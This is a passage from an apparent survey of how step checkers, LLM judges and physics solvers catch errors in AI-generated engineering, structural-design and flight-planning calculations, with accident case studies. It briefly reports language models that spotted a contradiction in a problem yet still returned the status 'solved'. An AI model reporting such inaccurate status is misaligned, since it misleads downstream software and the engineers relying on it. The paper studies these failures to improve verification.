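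When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use Python for arithmetic, their arithmetic marks improved but their marks for choosing formulas stayed the same. Wang and colleagues had found much the same with medical calculations, where using code removed most arithmetic errors but didn't correct wrong formulas.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to identify the flow conditions, check that the formula applied to them, and justify the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for stating assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2, but its score for choosing the formula hardly changed (1.62 to 1.64). Any rule that requires a chain to contain a certain line can fail in the same way, because a model can write "this formula applies here" whether or not it does.

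Giving the model formulas along with the conditions under which they hold looks more promising. Zheng and colleagues built a library of 847 equations, listed the conditions for each, and put the relevant entries in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score rose by 7.6 points, and fabrications such as invented formulas fell by 61%.

These scores are less reliable than EngTrace's. The judge's marks agreed reasonably well with an expert's on 62 solutions, but the judge was slightly lenient on physical plausibility. The paper also has inconsistencies, including an average human mark of 2.22 on a scale that ends at 2. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but some differences between topics are very large. GPT-5.2 averaged 93.1 on problems that use Newtonian theory, a simple and widely published method for estimating pressure, and 12.0 on problems about viscous interaction,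 a more obscure effect in the air close to the vehicle's surface. Its overall average of 87.9 would be a poor basis for certifying it to do viscous interaction calculations.

### Errors that spread from stage to stage

Neither of these tests accounts for how one mistake affects the steps that depend on it. Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, tried to include this effect in the score. They tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on 696 engineering problems with diagrams. Each solution had to follow eight stages, including assumptions, reading the diagram, choosing equations, algebra and the final answer.

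In one fluid mechanics example, a model makes a wrong assumption and therefore chooses the wrong equation. Its integration follows logically from that equation, but the coefficients are wrong because the equation is. A grader who compared each line with a reference would mark the integration wrong, while one who checked only whether each line follows from the last would mark it right. Either grader could miss that the error began with the assumption.

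Wasiq and colleagues had an LLM judge score each stage separately out of 10, and then reduced the score of any stage that depended on a faulty one:

adjusted score = own score × average adjusted score of the stages it depends on / 10

Suppose the assumptions score 4, and the equations, algebra and final answer each score 10. If each stage depends only on the one before, all four adjusted scores are 4, so their average is 4 instead of 8.5. The unadjusted scores still show that the problem started with the assumptions.

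When an LLM judge scored all eight stages in a single pass, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.0. Under the full method, neither it nor the other model tested, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged more than 4 in any subject. The formula itself causes some of this drop, so a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. But the full method's scores differed from human graders' by only 0.67 points on average, which suggests that the single-pass score was far too high. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

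The formula can carry a fault into later scores only after the judge has found it. If the judge gives the wrong assumption 10 out of 10, no later score changes. The method can detect some omissions without the judge, because a simple program deducts points when one of the eight stages is missing. Most step checkers cannot do this. But if the assumptions stage is present and leaves out the one assumption that matters, only the judge can catch the omission.

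## Structural design checked by a finite-element solver

Structural design has no single right answer, because many beams can carry the same load. But a computer can test a proposed beam without a reference solution by calculating whether it is strong and stiff enough. Engineers do this with a finite-element solver, a program that divides a structure into small elements joined at points called nodes. It calculates how far the nodes move under load and what forces the elements carry, both of which building codes limit.

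No published study appears to have tested a trained step checker on structural design. Researchers have instead connected language models to solvers. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed dimensions, and a solver and a program that applies building-code limits determined whether the design passed. Both checks are deterministic, so a fluent explanation from the language model can't change the result.

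### Three layers of checks and a repair loop

The system checks the solver, the model of the structure and the finished design separately, because each can be wrong while the other two are right.

Luo and colleagues tested the solver on ten standard problems, two for each of the five types of structure it handles (simply supported beams, cantilevers, continuous beams, trusses and frames). For the simplest beams, its results must be within 1% of the textbook formulas. For most of the others, they must be within 2–3% of a separate model built in ANSYS, a commercial program. The solver passed all ten tests, which run again whenever somebody changes its code.

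An accurate solver can still analyse the wrong structure, for example if the language model mistakes the total length of a beam for its span. Before each analysis, a program checks that the structure has nodes, that at least one direction of movement is fixed, and that the loads are in place. A structure can pass these checks and still be free to move, since a beam in a plane needs three such restraints to stay in place. The system then draws the structure with its supports and loads and asks the user to confirm it. Protection against a misread request depends largely on this confirmation.

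The last layer compares the results with code limits. A simply supported beam may deflect by 1/250 of its span, a cantilever by 1/200, and a continuous beam or frame by 1/300. Stress must stay within the design strength of the material, and compressed truss members must not be too slender. The program lists every violation and its size, and the loop feeds that list back to the language model:

violations = check(solve(design))

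next design = language model(current design, violations)

A 6 m simply supported beam, for example, is allowed to deflect by up to 24 mm. If the solver calculates 29 mm, the program reports that the deflection is 21% over the limit and tells the model to deepen the section or use a higher grade of material. Making a rectangular beam 7% deeper would reduce the deflection to about 23.7 mm. A higher grade of steel would hardly help, because stronger steel is no stiffer. But bad advice does little harm here, since the solver also tests the next design.

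The loop stops when the list is empty or after ten rounds. A second stage then tries to improve designs that pass but score poorly on safety, economy, efficiency or sustainability. The language model proposes three alternatives, and each goes through the solver again.

### What a compliance rate of 98.6% measures

Luo and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 44 cases, with and without the loop.

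| Structure | Cases | Runs that comply without the loop | Runs that comply with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

About six of the 440 runs with the loop ended with a non-compliant design, all of them frames. The loop can change the size of the members but not their arrangement, so it can't repair a frame with a poor layout. The system marked these designs as failed and listed the remaining violations, which is far better for certification than a low score that somebody has to interpret.

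The improvement seems to come from the solver and the code checker rather than from the language model. Without the loop, a single prompt, one agent with tools and five cooperating agents all reached the same 56.8%. DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reached 100% with the loop on a subset of five cases, though five cases are too few to rule out a difference between the models.

The 98.6% figure is less impressive as evidence of safety. The loop keeps revising the design until the checker lists no violations, and a run counts as successful if that same checker lists none. The test therefore measures how often the loop can satisfy its checker. To rely on the checker, an engineer would need to know how often it accepts a bad design, which this test can't measure. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

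Nobody confirmed the drawings during the test. A script gave default answers wherever the system would have asked the user, so the results don't show how many misread requests a person would catch. The 440 runs are also closer to 44 tests, because the language model's setting made its first proposal almost identical each time.

The paper is inconsistent about which beams needed the loop. According to its description of the test set, 8 of the 12 simply supported beams start too small and none of the continuous beams do. In the results, every simply supported beam complies from the start, but four of the nine continuous beams don't.

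### A beam that passes without load factors

A loop like this can accept an unsafe design if it starts from the wrong loads. Suppose a simply supported beam spans 6 m. It carries a permanent load of 6 kN/m from its own weight and the floor, and a variable load of 4 kN/m from people and furniture. The largest bending moment, at the middle of the span, is

moment = load × span² / 8 = (6 + 4) × 6² / 8 = 45 kN m

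A beam with a bending strength of 55 kN m passes. But codes require engineers to increase the loads before they check strength, because real loads can be heavier than expected. The basic Eurocode standard, EN 1990, recommends factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones:

moment = (1.35 × 6 + 1.5 × 4) × 6² / 8 = 14.1 × 6² / 8 = 63.5 kN m

The beam is now 13% too weak. It would also fail under China's current factors of 1.3 and 1.5, which give 62.1 kN m.

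None of the three layers has to notice. One of the standard beams in Luo and colleagues' solver tests happens to have a bending moment of exactly 45 kN m, and the solver reproduces its deflection and stress perfectly. It would be just as accurate with the larger load. The drawing would show a 6 m beam carrying 10 kN/m, as the user requested, and the code check would correctly find that 45 is less than 55. The deflection limit might not help, because engineers normally calculate deflection from unfactored loads. (In a shallow steel beam, that limit can demand a bigger section and hide the omission.)

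This is the same kind of error as the missing carboplatin cap. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), which covers simulations of heat, fluids and chemical reactions, calls a similar problem "silent drift". In silent drift, an unchecked value from an early stage passes through all the later ones because nothing requires anyone to examine it again.

Luo and colleagues name limits on deflection, stress and slenderness but don't say whether their system applies load factors or combinations. Each simply supported beam in the test set has one load (15, 25 or 40 kN/m), not divided into permanent and variable parts. If the program uses that load for every check, either it is unfactored and the strength check is too lenient, or it is factored and the deflection check is too strict. A structural engineer could allow for this, but Luo and colleagues also built a web interface for non-experts, who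 probably wouldn't.

Most of their test designs may have been stronger than they needed to be. The lowest safety factor in each design averaged 6.7 with the loop, while the Eurocode factors raise the load in the example by only 41%. But the weakest designs could have been well below 6.7, and the loop had lowered the average from 10.4 by removing material that the checker flagged as unnecessary.

At least one published system omits the load-combination factors. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026; a different Luo) describes a similar loop for whole buildings. The system takes the worst result from the unfactored gravity, wind and earthquake cases, on the grounds that this is already a conservative upper bound. That would not be true for the beam, where the worst unfactored case is 45 kN m and the code requires 63.5 kN m.

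The omission matters less in their system than it would for the beam. Most of their limits concern the movement and stiffness of the whole building, such as how far one floor sways relative to the next, and codes often use unfactored loads for these checks. But passing these checks is weak evidence that each beam and column is strong enough. They had to leave out a limit on column compression because their software doesn't report the forces in individual members.

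### Replacing the solver with a language model

Jiang and colleagues come closest to giving each revision of a structural design a step score. After every change, their solver reports a margin for each limit:

margin = (limit − calculated value) / limit

(The sign is reversed for minimum requirements.) A negative margin means the design breaks the limit. With a limit of 55 kN m, the beam above has a margin of +0.18 for the unfactored moment and −0.15 for the factored one. Jiang and colleagues call these margins a "physics process reward", but they come from a formula rather than a trained model. The margins are exact for the limits and loads in the program but don't account for any others.

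To see how much the solver contributes, they replaced its verdict with that of an LLM judge and left the rest of the system unchanged. They tested both versions on 60 buildings, three times each:

| | Solver decides | LLM judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Designs accepted | 77.8% | 49.4% |
| Designs that the solver confirms | 77.8% | 20.6% |
| Accepted designs that don't comply | 0% | 58.4% |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the solver is also the standard of comparison. But more than half of the designs the judge accepted broke a limit, and a stronger judge did hardly better, at 56.9%. Both judges received the request, the code limits and the design's dimensions but no solver output, so they had to estimate from the dimensions how the building would behave. A judge that could read the solver's results might do much better, but this experiment didn't test one.

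Jiang and colleagues found that many designs that passed the solver's checks failed additional checks outside the loop. For buildings that needed a change of layout, 91.3% of the designs proposed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed inside the loop. When the researchers also simulated recorded earthquakes and wind on the finished designs and applied one construction rule, only 35.6% passed every check.

The construction rule caused much of the loss. China's seismic code requires the clear span of a beam to be at least four times its depth, but the loop wasn't given this limit. To meet the limits it did have, it usually made columns thicker before it tried a different layout. Thicker columns leave less space between them, and in this system they also make the beams deeper. If columns are 1.5 m thick and their centres are 6 m apart, the clear span is 4.5 m and the standard beam is 1.2 m deep, which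 gives a ratio of 3.75, below the required minimum of 4.

When Jiang and colleagues added the rule to the loop, the share of designs that passed the loop's own checks fell from 91.3% to 61.5%, but the share that passed every check, inside and outside the loop, rose from 35.6% to 45.4%. A certifier who compared only the pass rates inside the loop would have chosen the worse system. The outside checks aren't fully independent, because they use the same physical model of the building as the loop. Nobody has published comparable outside checks for Luo and colleagues' 98.6%.

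### Analysis scripts that run but are wrong

In both of these loops, prewritten code turns the dimensions into a solver model. Other researchers have language models write the solver model, as a script of nodes, elements, supports and loads. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 building frames with three common programs in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*. They counted a script as correct only if the forces it produced throughout the frame matched a reference.

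| | OpenSees | SAP2000 | ETABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one prompt | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one prompt | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Geng and colleagues' system of several agents | 98% | 100% | 99% |

The zero scores for SAP2000 and ETABS are the less dangerous failures, because these commercial programs rejected the scripts over faults such as a misnamed table, leaving no results to use. The open-source program OpenSees ran 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts, but only 18% of the model's scripts were correct, so nearly two in three of those that ran gave wrong forces. Every Gemini 3 Pro script that ran was correct. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

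Geng and colleagues show three of GPT-5.2's mistakes on a frame whose three bays are three, two and four storeys high. One script ran a beam from the leftmost column to the rightmost, over the lower middle bay. Another connected supports to each other, and a third left out nodes the frame needed. Each command can be valid by itself, so the errors are in how the steps fit together.

Fixed code can detect some of these mistakes without a reference. An earlier paper from the same group, *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that checks for duplicate nodes, duplicate elements, elements that end where there is no node, and nodes that no element uses. If it finds any, the language models rebuild the geometry. The system got 18 of the 20 frames right in all ten attempts and the other two in nine.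 An older version without these checks had accuracy as low as 60% on some frames. The design of the agents also changed between versions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checks alone.

The same checks would miss at least two of GPT-5.2's three mistakes. The overlong beam and the link between supports both end at existing nodes, duplicate nothing and need not leave any node unused. The checks would catch the third mistake, a missing node, only if some element still ended there. If the script left out both the node and its elements, the remaining parts would be consistent.

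Geng and colleagues also suggest comparing results across the three programs, as engineering firms often do. But in their system, all three scripts come from one file that describes the frame. If that file contains the wrong height for a storey, all three programs will calculate the same wrong forces. The comparison can reveal an error in translating the file into one program's format, but not an error in interpreting the user's request.

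*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models often produce a structural model that is wrong. It tested nine combinations of language model and settings on 50 standard analysis tasks, three times each. With only general instructions, 87.0% of attempts produced a structural model, but only 25.0% produced one that matched the reference, and 22.0% met every requirement. With specialised instructions and checks for each type of structure, 82.9% met every requirement. GLM-5.2 did best with 97.3%, compared with 91.3% for GPT-5.5 and 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

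Consistency was lower, with only 67.3% of tasks succeeding in all three attempts even with the specialised instructions. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, found a similar limit when models wrote finite-element code rather than scripts for an existing program. No model scored above 78.8% on Pass³, which measures success in all three attempts, even when it could run and revise its code. Running the code helped models solve some tasks that had always failed before, but it also made some results worse.

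These tests use simple structures. The frames in both of Geng and colleagues' papers are flat and rectangular. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026), a comparable system averaged 90% accuracy on ten three-dimensional frames. At that error rate, a design office would need to check every analysis.

### Measurements that contradict the physics

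A solver also can't detect a contradiction with information it never receives. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and a physically impossible one. In one pair, a 7.8 m beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version reports a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end. A solver needs only the dimensions, stiffnesses and loads, so it would calculate the lift without using the gauge reading, and someone would have to compare the two.

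Two current language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems without being told that some might be impossible. The older Claude Sonnet 5 rejected only three. In the beam problem, it treated the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

Three other recent models failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of those 12 answers, the model pointed out the contradiction, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported the status "solved". Other AI models judged whether the answers mentioned the flaw, and numerical checks confirmed the corrections. An engineer who read the whole answer would notice the warning, but software that passed only the status and the numbers to the next stage would lose it.

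Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for a reason. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

Status fields can mislead in a design loop too. In Luo and colleagues' test, every run ended with the software status "success", including the six whose reports marked the design as failed, because the status meant only that the program had finished.

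### The Sleipner A platform

Long before language models existed, engineers relied on a faulty analysis to build the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. On 23 August 1991, the base sank in a fjord near Stavanger while builders were lowering it into the water to prepare for attaching the deck. A wall gave way at a depth of about 65 m, water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base broke up on the seabed. Nobody was hurt, but a commonly cited estimate puts the loss at about $700 million.

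The Norwegian research institute SINTEF investigated the accident. The base was a cluster of large hollow cells, with small triangular spaces where three cells met. Seawater filled these spaces and pressed on the surrounding walls. The designers had used NASTRAN, an established finite-element program, but had divided this part of the structure into elements that represented it poorly, so they underestimated the shear forces in the walls by 47%. They also anchored some of the steel reinforcement badly at the joints. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 m, close to the depth at which the wall gave way.

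This design might well have passed Luo and colleagues' three layers of checks. NASTRAN could solve standard problems correctly, so a test of the solver would have found nothing wrong. A drawing of the base would have shown the intended shape, supports and water pressure. The code check would have compared the wall's strength with a force just over half the real one. Load factors wouldn't have covered the difference either. The force was underestimated by 47%, so the true force was 1.89 times the calculated one, while the Eurocode factors in the beam example add only 41%.

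A short hand calculation could have exposed the error without a reference solution. A wall under uniform water pressure passes half of the total force to each end, however the analyst divides it into elements. Seawater at a depth of 65 m exerts about 650 kN on each square metre, so each end of a 4 m wide wall would have to carry about 650 × 4 / 2 = 1,300 kN per metre of height. An analysis with the same 47% error would give about 690 kN.

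## Fuel, weight and route calculations in flight planning

The inputs to a flight plan can change until the aircraft's doors close, whereas a beam's span and loads seldom change after an engineer has checked them. A line of the plan can therefore be right when written and wrong half an hour later. The fuel calculation is also circular, because an aircraft burns fuel to carry its fuel.

### A chain that loops back on itself

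An airline's dispatcher, who prepares the plan, starts with the route and the wind, which together determine how long the aircraft spends in the air. For 3,000 km at 850 km/h against a 50 km/h headwind,

time = 3,000 / (850 − 50) = 3.75 hours

Someone who adds the wind instead of subtracting it gets 3.33 hours, and the plan lacks fuel for 25 minutes of flight.

The dispatcher next calculates trip fuel, which the aircraft burns between take-off and landing, then adds reserves for delays, a diversion to another airport, and a final margin. For a jet, that margin usually covers 30 minutes of circling. Fuel, payload and the empty aircraft add up to the take-off weight, which must stay within limits. The load must also be balanced, because an aircraft is hard to control if its centre of gravity is too far forward or back. Finally, the crew uses the weight to calculate engine thrust and take-off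 speeds for the runway.

Suppose an aircraft weighs 110 tonnes with its payload but no fuel, must land with 5 tonnes in reserve, and burns a sixth of its take-off weight on this route. (For a fixed distance, speed and wind, a fixed share is a reasonable approximation.)

trip fuel = take-off weight / 6

take-off weight = 110 + 5 + trip fuel

Trip fuel and take-off weight depend on each other, so the dispatcher or a program has to repeat the calculation until the results stop changing. The aircraft weighs 115 tonnes without trip fuel, and a first calculation from that weight gives 19.2 tonnes of trip fuel. Adding that fuel raises the weight to 134.2 tonnes and the trip fuel to 22.4. Further rounds give 22.9 and then 23.0, for a take-off weight of 138 tonnes. A chain that stops after the first round contains no wrong arithmetic, but it leaves out necessary steps, as in the carboplatin cap example,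 and the aircraft would land with 1.8 tonnes of fuel instead of 5.

Now suppose another 5 tonnes of cargo arrive late, and the runway allows at most 143 tonnes that day.

| | Original plan | More cargo, same fuel | More cargo, fuel recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without fuel | 110 t | 115 t | 115 t |
| Fuel loaded | 28 t | 28 t | 29 t |
| Take-off weight | 138 t | 143 t | 144 t |
| Fuel left at landing | 5 t | 4.2 t | 5 t |
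| Within the runway limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

Recalculating the fuel shows that some of the cargo must be left behind. A dispatcher who only adds the cargo to the old take-off weight would miss this, because the total of 143 tonnes is within the limit.

This is awkward for a step checker that scores each line using only the text up to that point. The line "trip fuel is 23 tonnes" deserved its high score, and a later line about cargo doesn't change that score. To catch the error, the checker has to give a low score to whichever later line uses the old fuel figure.

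### Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, Air Canada Flight 143 ran out of fuel on its way from Montreal to Edmonton via Ottawa. The pilots glided the Boeing 767 from 41,000 feet to a former air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and all 69 people on board survived. Lockwood investigated the accident for the Canadian government and reported the findings in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985).

The fuel gauges would normally have revealed the shortage, but a technician had found all three displays blank the day before, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-233 C-GAUN, Saturday 23 July 1983*. Staff therefore had to measure the depth of the fuel with sticks in the tanks. A chart converted centimetres to litres, but staff had to convert litres to kilograms by hand, as the Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations* (1985) explain.

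In Montreal they measured 7,682 litres and multiplied by 1.77. Code7700's *case study air canada 143* quotes the inquiry's finding that this factor converts litres to pounds, while the factor for kilograms is about 0.8. The 767 was the only type in Air Canada's fleet that used kilograms, according to View from the Wing's *Both Engines Died At 41,000 Feet*, and its flight plan called for at least 22,300 kg. The error spreads through the rest of the calculation:

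| | With 1.77 | With 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board | 13,597 "kg" | 6,146 kg |
| Fuel still needed | 8,703 "kg" | 16,154 kg |
| Litres to add | 4,917 | 20,193 |
| Real weight of fuel after loading | about 10,100 kg | 22,300 kg |

About 5,000 litres went into the tanks, a quarter of what the flight needed. The only error in the calculation was the factor of 1.77. Working backwards with the same factor didn't reveal it, because (7,682 + 4,917) × 1.77 is 22,300, the amount the plan required. Staff in Ottawa also received the factor 1.77, so their calculation repeated the mistake. The flight computer couldn't detect the error either, because it subtracted the fuel burned from the starting quantity the pilots had entered.

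Somebody could have found the error without a reference solution. The industry called the conversion factor "specific gravity", although that term means density relative to water. A value of 1.77 would make jet fuel much denser than water, but jet fuel floats on water. A line of code that rejected any density outside 0.75–0.85 kg per litre would have stopped the calculation, as would software that tracks units. Air Canada instead changed its charts so that staff no longer had to convert litres to kilograms by hand, the step where the error occurred.

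### A take-off weight that was 100 tonnes too low

A wrong number can also enter the calculations after the dispatcher has finished. On 20 March 2009, the crew of Emirates Flight 407, an Airbus A340-500 leaving Melbourne for Dubai, used a laptop to calculate thrust and take-off speeds. They entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9, so the program produced thrust settings and speeds that were far too low for the aircraft's actual weight. The tail struck the runway, and the aircraft ran past the end before climbing away with serious damage. The crew returned to Melbourne and landed safely.

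A lightly loaded A340-500 can weigh 262.9 tonnes, so a simple range check on the laptop would have accepted that figure. A reviewer who looked only at the results would have seen speeds that matched the weight on the screen. The flight computer held nearly the right weight, so comparing it with the laptop's figure could have exposed the error. The crew's procedures included such comparisons, but the error went undetected.

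The two accidents call for different checks. In Melbourne, a second weight figure was already in the cockpit, and fixed code could have compared the two. In Montreal, the gauges were blank, so there was no independent measurement to compare with, only repetitions of the same calculation.

### Knowledge questions and short predictions

Researchers have tested language models on aviation tasks, but most of these tasks are very different from a dispatcher's calculations. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) contains 300 multiple-choice questions on ground operations, regulations and related topics, including some dispatch rules. By 29 June 2026, the best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, had answered 82.7% correctly. Aviation professionals at a conference scored around 95%, though they were a small, self-selected group and answered only some of the questions.

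The questions on US regulations were the hardest, with an average of 53% wrong answers, partly because of errors in the answer key. On several questions, nearly all the models chose an answer that fitted the regulation better than the one in the key. Brooker and Hughes corrected the key for two of these questions, including one about the dispatcher's duty to brief the captain.

A model might also know a rule but fail to apply it, for example by correctly answering a question about reserves and then leaving them out of a fuel calculation. Brooker and Hughes deliberately exclude safety-critical functions and caution that a high score doesn't make a model fit for deployment.

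In *PilotBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict an aircraft's next position, speed and attitude from recent flight data. (This Wu also led *FLY-EVAL++*, discussed below, but not the medical studies above.) The team recorded 708 flight segments from two types of light aircraft, mostly circuits close to an airport. In a comparison of nine set-ups, a conventional forecasting program had an average error of 7.01, while language models had errors of 11 to 14. The gap was widest during climb and approach.

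These predictions involve physics, but they cover only the next moment of a flight already under way. The model doesn't have to choose a fuel load, check a weight limit or carry a result through several calculations.

### Predictions that are consistent but wrong

*FLY-EVAL++* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same flights to build a set of deterministic checks. It extended the predictions to three steps ahead and fully scored 21 models that could reliably produce the required 45 fields. Some checks need the recorded flight as a reference and others don't, so the results show how much the reference contributes.

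Without a recording, code can check whether the predicted values are possible and agree with each other. One model predicted a bank angle of 28.7° and a turn rate of 0.8° per second at 250 knots. At that speed and bank angle, an aircraft would normally turn at about 2.4° per second, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Broad limits on single values are less useful. For example, the upper limit for airspeed is 500 knots, although the highest ground speed in the recorded flights was 106 knots.

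Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy:

| One-step prediction | Physical consistency | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 64.5% |

The safety score depends on how closely the predicted airspeed, altitude and vertical speed match the recording. A prediction gets no credit for airspeed if it is off by 5 knots or more, or for altitude if it is off by 10 feet or more. DeepSeek-V3 would have looked marginally better than Gemini on the consistency checks alone.

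Wu and colleagues also tried a safety score that needs no recording and checks only whether predicted values fall within broad limits. On the three-step task, every model got the same score. A dispatcher planning a future flight would have no recording of it, and so could use only checks like this one.

### Valid routes without enough energy

Route planning is closer to a dispatcher's work. *Chain-of-Thought Flight Planner* (2025), by researchers at George Washington University and colleagues, uses a language model to route electric aircraft around wind hazards. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026), which has some of the same authors, reports that a high share of the planner's plans were valid.

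A successor, FRAMe, has more detailed results. In *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave language models an origin, a destination and two to seven no-fly zones near Dallas. The model writes a list of waypoints, and fixed geometric rules check that the route connects the right places, stays inside the permitted area and crosses no forbidden zone. These checks don't require a reference route.

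| | Valid routes, model alone | Valid routes, full system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 93.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 55.6% |

The full system adds earlier successful routes to the prompt and has a second model review each plan. A classical route-finding algorithm produced a valid route every time because its design guarantees one. The language models' advantage is that they can follow a request made in ordinary words, such as one to stay well away from hazards.

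One published example shows that the checks do not account for an aircraft's range. Asked to keep as far as possible from two no-fly zones, o4-mini routed the aircraft north to the edge of the permitted area, then east, then south. The route passed both the geometric checks and a model's review of whether it matched the request. Based on the published coordinates, it is about 262 km long, while a straight line of about 164 km would also have avoided both zones. An aircraft with a range of 200 km could fly the straight line but would run out of energy on the longer route.

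Tabrizian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model battery limits, vehicle dynamics or other traffic, so their system treats the route as a separate problem. In a flight plan, a longer route needs more fuel, which adds weight and may make the runway too short. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a drone route planner that would account for fuel and wind, but as a future capability.

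None of these studies had a model calculate trip fuel, reserves, take-off weight and balance for an airline flight. None tested a trained step checker on a flight plan, and such a test may not have been published.

### Step labels from formal planning problems

A way to train such a checker exists, at least in outline. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) generated step labels from problems written in PDDL, a formal planning language that specifies which conditions must hold before each action and what the action changes.

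None of the study's 11 problem types concerns flight planning, but the late cargo illustrates the idea. The action "release the flight" could require an up-to-date fuel calculation, and the action "add cargo" could make the existing one out of date. A program could then determine that nobody may release the flight straight after adding cargo, even though the fuel calculation was correct when the dispatcher did it.

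Pisano and Navigli's program starts from a given situation, tries several random actions and scores each one:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Impossible, because a required condition isn't met | 0 |
| Possible, but the goal is then out of reach | 0.25 |
| Possible, but someone must later return to an earlier situation | 0.5 |
| Valid, but not part of any best plan | 0.75 |
| Part of a best plan | 1 |

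The program then takes a best action and repeats the process from the new situation. This produced 984,974 labelled steps. Unlike a zero from sampled continuations, a zero here means that the step breaks a rule, even if a model could later recover from it. Producing the labels also requires neither human labellers nor a language model.

Pisano and Navigli added this material to the training of several mathematical checkers. They held back one type of planning problem, called Rooms, to test the checkers on unfamiliar rules. They also used MR-Ben, a test that includes reasoning in biology, physics, chemistry, medicine and logic.

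| Checker | First errors located in Rooms | Correct Rooms chains accepted | Average F1 outside mathematics (MR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 9.5% | 100% | 28.2 |
| The same, with planning data | 83.1% | 98.9% | 31.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 14.8% | 100% | 27.6 |
| The same, with planning data | 75.4% | 86.8% | 33.5 |

The improvement in Rooms is very large, and Qwen's checker raised almost no extra false alarms. But a program wrote all the planning steps from templates, so the style of Rooms was much more familiar than its rules. A flight plan written by a language model would look more like the chains in MR-Ben, where the gains were only 3.6 and 5.9 points and the scores remained low.

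Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples and concluded that planning data helped checkers detect invalid assumptions and other faults in how a solution sets up a problem. They suggest that practice with explicit conditions carries over to ordinary text. That would help catch errors between steps, but they give no counts for it.

Fuel is harder to represent than the situations in these problems, such as which block is on top of another. A formal rule can require a new fuel calculation when the cargo changes, but someone still has to calculate whether 28 tonnes is enough. As with the carboplatin guideline, ordinary code could enforce such rules if the airline recorded its plans in the same form, so a trained checker would be useful mainly for plans in free text. If whoever wrote the rules forgot to require a new fuel calculation after cargo is added, the code would accept the old figure and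 the training labels would mark it as correct.

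## Errors missed across the cases and methods that check the links between steps

The outdated fuel figure and the missing carboplatin cap are both errors between steps. The table shows which of five such errors each of four kinds of check can detect. "Measured" means researchers tested the check on that error or on the closest type they had. "Argued" means the answer follows from how the check works.

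| Error | Learned step score | LLM judge | Recomputation | Domain solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | Measured: flagged 53% of missed medical prerequisites | Measured: GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of faulty steps in chains with a missed safety check | Argued: no, there is no line to recompute | Argued: no, it accepts a beam without load factors |
| Changed unit | Measured: flagged 97.5% of wrong calculations, units and doses, counted together | Argued: yes, if the chain states both units | Argued: no, the arithmetic is the same in any unit | Argued: only if the result breaks a limit |
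| Changed assumption | Measured: best open-source checker scored 71 on subtly altered statements (humans 82, guessing 50) | Argued: only if the chain states the assumption | Argued: no, the numbers stay the same | Argued: no, it takes loads and supports as given |
| Wrong input carried forward | Measured: flagged 71% of medical steps that contradict another step | Measured, with a reference: caught 72–87% of wrong digits in intermediate values | Argued: no, 5 × (255 + 25) is 1,400 | Measured: no, nearly two in three GPT-5.2 scripts that ran gave wrong forces |
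| Rule used outside its range | Measured: flagged 81% of medical steps that apply knowledge from other patients or settings | Measured, with a reference: caught 13–37% of misstated rules | Measured: caught 0 of 60 misstated rules | Argued: partly, but its own model has limits, as with Sleipner A |

The percentages come from different tests, mostly with planted errors, so they can't be used to rank the checks. The 97.5% figure also includes plain arithmetic errors, and the figure for unit errors alone could be much lower.

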